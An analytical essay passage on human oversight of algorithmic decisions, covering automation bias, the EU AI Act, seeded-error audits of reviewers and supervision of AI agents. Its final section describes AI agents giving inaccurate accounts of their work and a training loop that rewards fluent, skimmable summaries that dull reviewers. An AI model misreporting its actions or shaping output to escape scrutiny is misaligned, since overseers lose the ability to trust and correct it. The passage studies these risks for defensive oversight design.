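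Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet its duty just by adding a warning to the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But a provider could also go too far, for example by attaching doubts to every output so that reviewers reject more of them. The provider would look careful, while the deployer and the people affected would lose the benefit of the good recommendations that reviewers rejected.

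The Act exempts a system in a listed field from this duty if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. The provider decides this itself before the system goes on sale. The reasoning behind the exemption can fail because of automation bias, since software officially meant only to support a decision may in practice determine it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption.

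Proving that a reviewer had automation bias is harder still. A rejected claimant sees only one decision, and the reviewer could have wrongly approved the AI's recommendation because of bias, bad luck or reasonable trust in a reliable system. Establishing bias normally takes many decisions, preferably in an experiment, and recreating an office's working conditions for a court case would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions reviewers received and when they made each decision.

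Such records can expose the worst cases. An official who approved a 30-page file in 20 seconds clearly didn't read it. A longer time proves much less, as the process control experiment with wrong diagnoses showed.

The court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example about hiring software whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The software invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men to interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the list fails the provider's test. However, inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer might reasonably judge the list fair, and European discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics. If the reviewer approves the list, the court can't tell whether they over-relied on the software until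 it decides whether the list was unfair.

### Whether review rules protect people or the system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and correcting only those cases. He also argued that the policies can legitimise faulty systems. An agency that promises human review can answer critics of its software by pointing to the reviewer, and can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong, while the software remains faulty.

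Green proposes that an agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the system. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which can now usually assume that its reviewers will catch errors until somebody shows otherwise.

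The evidence partly supports Green's first objection. Most judges in the bail study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County often resisted faulty scores. Gaube and colleagues defend human oversight on similar grounds, as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards are in place.

A rule requiring human review can prevent errors or add them, depending on what the office would do without the rule. Suppose officials working alone make 40 errors in 1,000 claims, the software alone makes 60, and the software with a reviewer makes 50. If the office would have used the software anyway, requiring a reviewer prevents 10 errors. If the office would have kept deciding claims by hand, but adopted the software because the promise of human review made it acceptable, the rule adds 10 errors. Defenders of review rules tend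 to have the first situation in mind, while Green tends to have the second in mind. His proposal would help in both because the office would have to produce all three error figures before buying any software.

### Why agreement rates prove little

Offices often report how many recommendations their reviewers accept or overrule, because the software records this automatically. As in the first section's example, reviewers with the same agreement rate can get very different results. Suppose 30 of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations are wrong. The three reviewers in the table each overrule 30 recommendations, so each agrees with the software 97 percent of the time.

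| | Wrong advice overruled | Right advice overruled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect reviewer** | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mixed reviewer** | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| **Reviewer who catches nothing** | 0 | 30 | 60 |

A fourth reviewer who accepted everything would agree 100 percent of the time and leave 30 errors, as many as the mixed reviewer. If an office responded by demanding more overrides, it would get more, but it would have no reason to expect them to be correct.

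Agreement rates can't show whether human review was meaningful in the SCHUFA case either. A lender that refuses almost everyone with a low score may be following the score, or its staff may have read each application and reached the same conclusion. To estimate what staff would have decided without the score, the lender could hide it in a random sample of applications and see whether refusals change, as researchers did with the diagnostic assistant in the Madrid simulation.

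Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching how reviewers' behaviour changes. If reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, or if reviewers disagree with the AI less as the work becomes more complex, their attention may be fading. These signs are useful, but reviewers also get faster with experience, and an improved system should draw fewer objections. To tell the difference, the office needs some cases where it already knows the right answer.

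### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

An office can plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using software that adds images of weapons to scans of passengers' bags. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries and suggest that a missed one could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining.

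Suppose an office plants 100 errors and its reviewers catch 40. The standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 100, or about 4.9 percentage points, so the true catch rate is probably between 30 and 50 percent. That estimate is precise enough to show that the office can't count on its reviewers to stop most errors, but it isn't enough to judge individual reviewers. If ten reviewers each saw ten planted errors, someone who caught four could have a true catch rate from about 15 to 70 percent, so it would be unfair to discipline them for that result.

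A catch rate should also be reported with the share of correct recommendations the reviewer wrongly overrules, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations with 30 errors, a reviewer with a 40 percent catch rate removes 12 errors. If the same reviewer wrongly overrules just 2 percent of the 970 correct recommendations, they add about 19 errors, and the office ends up with about 37 instead of 30. This reviewer reduces the total only if they wrongly overrule less than about 1.2 percent of the correct recommendations.

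To measure how often a reviewer wrongly overrules the software, it is easier to re-examine the overrides, since there are only about 31 in this example, than to plant recommendations known to be right. Planting is inefficient when the rate is this low, because a reviewer who accepted 100 out of 100 planted recommendations could still be wrongly overruling 3 percent of correct ones. A colleague could decide each overruled case again without knowing what the software or the reviewer had concluded, with some accepted cases mixed in so that the colleague can't guess which were overruled.

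The same records would provide the count Meehl asked clinicians to keep. The office could note whether each override was based on a documented fact or on a doubt the reviewer couldn't explain, and later compare how often each kind proved right. If 51 of 60 overrides based on facts were right, but only 14 of 40 based on doubt were, the office could tell reviewers to stop reversing recommendations on doubt alone.

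Someone has to remove each planted error before it affects a real claimant or patient. The errors also have to resemble the system's real mistakes, or the office will measure how well reviewers spot obvious fakes. If it plants 10 errors in every 1,000 cases, it needs 10,000 cases to reach 100 planted errors. Planting 30 per 1,000 is three times as fast, but it nearly doubles the total number of errors reviewers see, and people who keep finding errors tend to check more carefully. The measured catch rate may then be higher than the rate in ordinary work.

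Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this is workplace surveillance. An employer could collect the data to improve oversight and later use it in performance reviews. Reviewers who know that their pay depends on finding planted errors may learn to look for signs that an error was planted, which doesn't help them find real errors.

### What makes people check more carefully

Once an office can measure its catch rate, it can test ways to raise that rate. Training reviewers with real failures can help, and so can a confidence score that separates right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers have also tested several changes to the reviewer's job.

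Making people answer for their decisions has had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer omission and commission errors than the others. But when Mosier and colleagues tried to make professional pilots accountable in the 1998 cockpit study, they found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did behave differently from the rest, but careful pilots may be more likely to say so.

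How carefully people review recommendations probably depends largely on which mistakes they have to answer for. If following official advice protects them from blame, as Albright thinks it did for Kentucky's judges, holding them accountable encourages them to defer to it. An employer who wants reviewers to check more would have to ask them to justify how they reached their decisions, including when they agreed with the software.

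*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that two-pilot crews still showed automation bias, as student pairs had in Skitka's earlier work. Training about the bias made no detectable difference, and neither did display messages telling pilots to verify what the automation reported. The simulator study could have missed a modest benefit, but its results are still discouraging for Article 14, which requires awareness of the bias, and for the written warnings in *Loomis*.

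The AI Act also relies on a second person when software identifies someone remotely, for example by their face. Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Governments can exempt the police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Checking separately may be important, because the pilots worked together. If two reviewers each catch 40 percent of errors and their misses are independent, between them they will catch 64 percent, but the second reviewer adds little if both find the same faces hard to tell apart.

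Forcing people to think before they see or accept advice has better evidence behind it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this in an experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to make their own decision first, some had to ask for the AI's suggestion, and some had to wait for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who received a suggestion with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others, so the method may be least effective for the reviewers who need it most.

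If reviewers record their decisions before seeing the software's recommendations, the office can also see every disagreement and arrange a second look at those cases. It gets a running record of how well reviewers do without help, which would reveal deskilling without switching the software off. The record is reliable only if reviewers take these first decisions seriously, and a busy official who knows the recommendation is about to appear may enter the first thing that comes to mind.

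Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is weaker. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* (2025) and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Complicated or misleading explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced people. The law-school questions described earlier were an exception. Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that encourage people to verify the answer themselves.

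Reducing reviewers' workload is the measure that best fits the early complacency experiments, in which people caught nearly every failure when monitoring was their only task. Mitchell and colleagues sensibly recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, but an office also has to decide how long a proper check takes.

In a hypothetical case, an official receives 1,200 claims in ten working days and has four minutes to check each one. The software has got 60 of them wrong. The example assumes that a four-minute check catches 20 percent of errors and a twelve-minute check catches 80 percent.

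| | Claims checked | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four minutes each** | 1,200 | 60 | 12 |
| **Twelve minutes each, chosen at random** | 400 | 20 | 16 |
| **Twelve minutes each, three officials** | 1,200 | 60 | 48 |

With one official, it would be better to check a third of the claims properly than to check all of them badly. But then no human would have looked at the other 800, and Article 22 restricts decisions made without human involvement. A law meant to guarantee human review can therefore lead an office that won't hire more staff to check every claim badly.

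All these measures have drawbacks, and most could lead reviewers to reject correct advice more often. The risks of under-reliance in the table are mainly plausible inferences, because many of the experiments focused on over-reliance.

| Measure | Main cost | How it could add under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Accountability** | Stress and time spent on justifications | People who are blamed mainly for accepting errors reject advice to be safe |
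| **Second reviewer** | Up to twice the staff time | Either person can block good advice |
| **Warnings and instructions** | Little, though they can make a weak safeguard look adequate | People become suspicious of all advice |
| **Deciding first** | A full unaided decision in every case | People cling to their first answer, as many did in the logic puzzles |
| **Forced waits and prompts** | Delay and annoyance | A prompt that asks only for objections produces weak ones |
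| **Explanations** | Time to read them | A poor explanation discredits a right answer |
| **Workload limits** | More staff or a longer queue | Extra time allows more mistaken objections as well as more good ones |

An office can't tell from this table which measure to choose. It could try one measure with a randomly chosen half of its reviewers, then compare the two halves' catch rates and wrong overrides.

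### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent makes the reviewer's job harder because it takes many steps, some of which may be impossible to undo. A radiologist reviews one diagnosis at a time, while a programmer supervising a coding agent may have to approve commands, follow a changing plan and inspect the finished code, all while wanting the task done. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

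One proposal is to require approval only for actions that need human judgement. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 2 are harmful, and both are among the 40 that delete files or send data outside the company. If the agent asks permission for everything, 1 request in 500 is for a harmful action. If it asks only about those 40, 1 in 20 is, so under the earlier model of what a check is worth, each check is worth 25 times as much. The danger is that the company chooses the wrong actions to check. If the agent does damage by editing a file, for example, nobody will be asked to approve the edit.

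The agent could also finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so the reviewer can judge related actions in context. Automatic tests could handle whatever doesn't require judgement. This division of labour has limits, because in the programming experiment described earlier, participants handed over most of the faulty code that had passed its tests.

Reviewers often depend on the agent's own account of what it did, which may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions. Organisations can also plant tests, such as asking the agent to summarise a file they have deliberately deleted. A reliable agent should report that the file is missing rather than invent a summary.

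Poor review could also affect later versions of the system. If a developer treats each approval as a sign of good work and trains the next model on it, a tired reviewer who approves anything fluent will reward fluency. The model may then learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next reviewer less careful. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and don't report an experiment that demonstrates it. A developer could break the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of review quality before training on them.

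*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence on deskilling doesn't support a claim that strong, because the Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear lasting loss. The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on this claim, since even an alert and skilled programmer can face more requests than anyone could examine. Breaks, planted errors and audits work even if reviewers don't notice their attention slipping.

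Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from having its output approved. This is particularly awkward for coding agents, because a programmer who uses one to finish work faster benefits from every approval. Separating the roles would mean paying a second programmer to review the work, which could use up much of the time the agent had saved.
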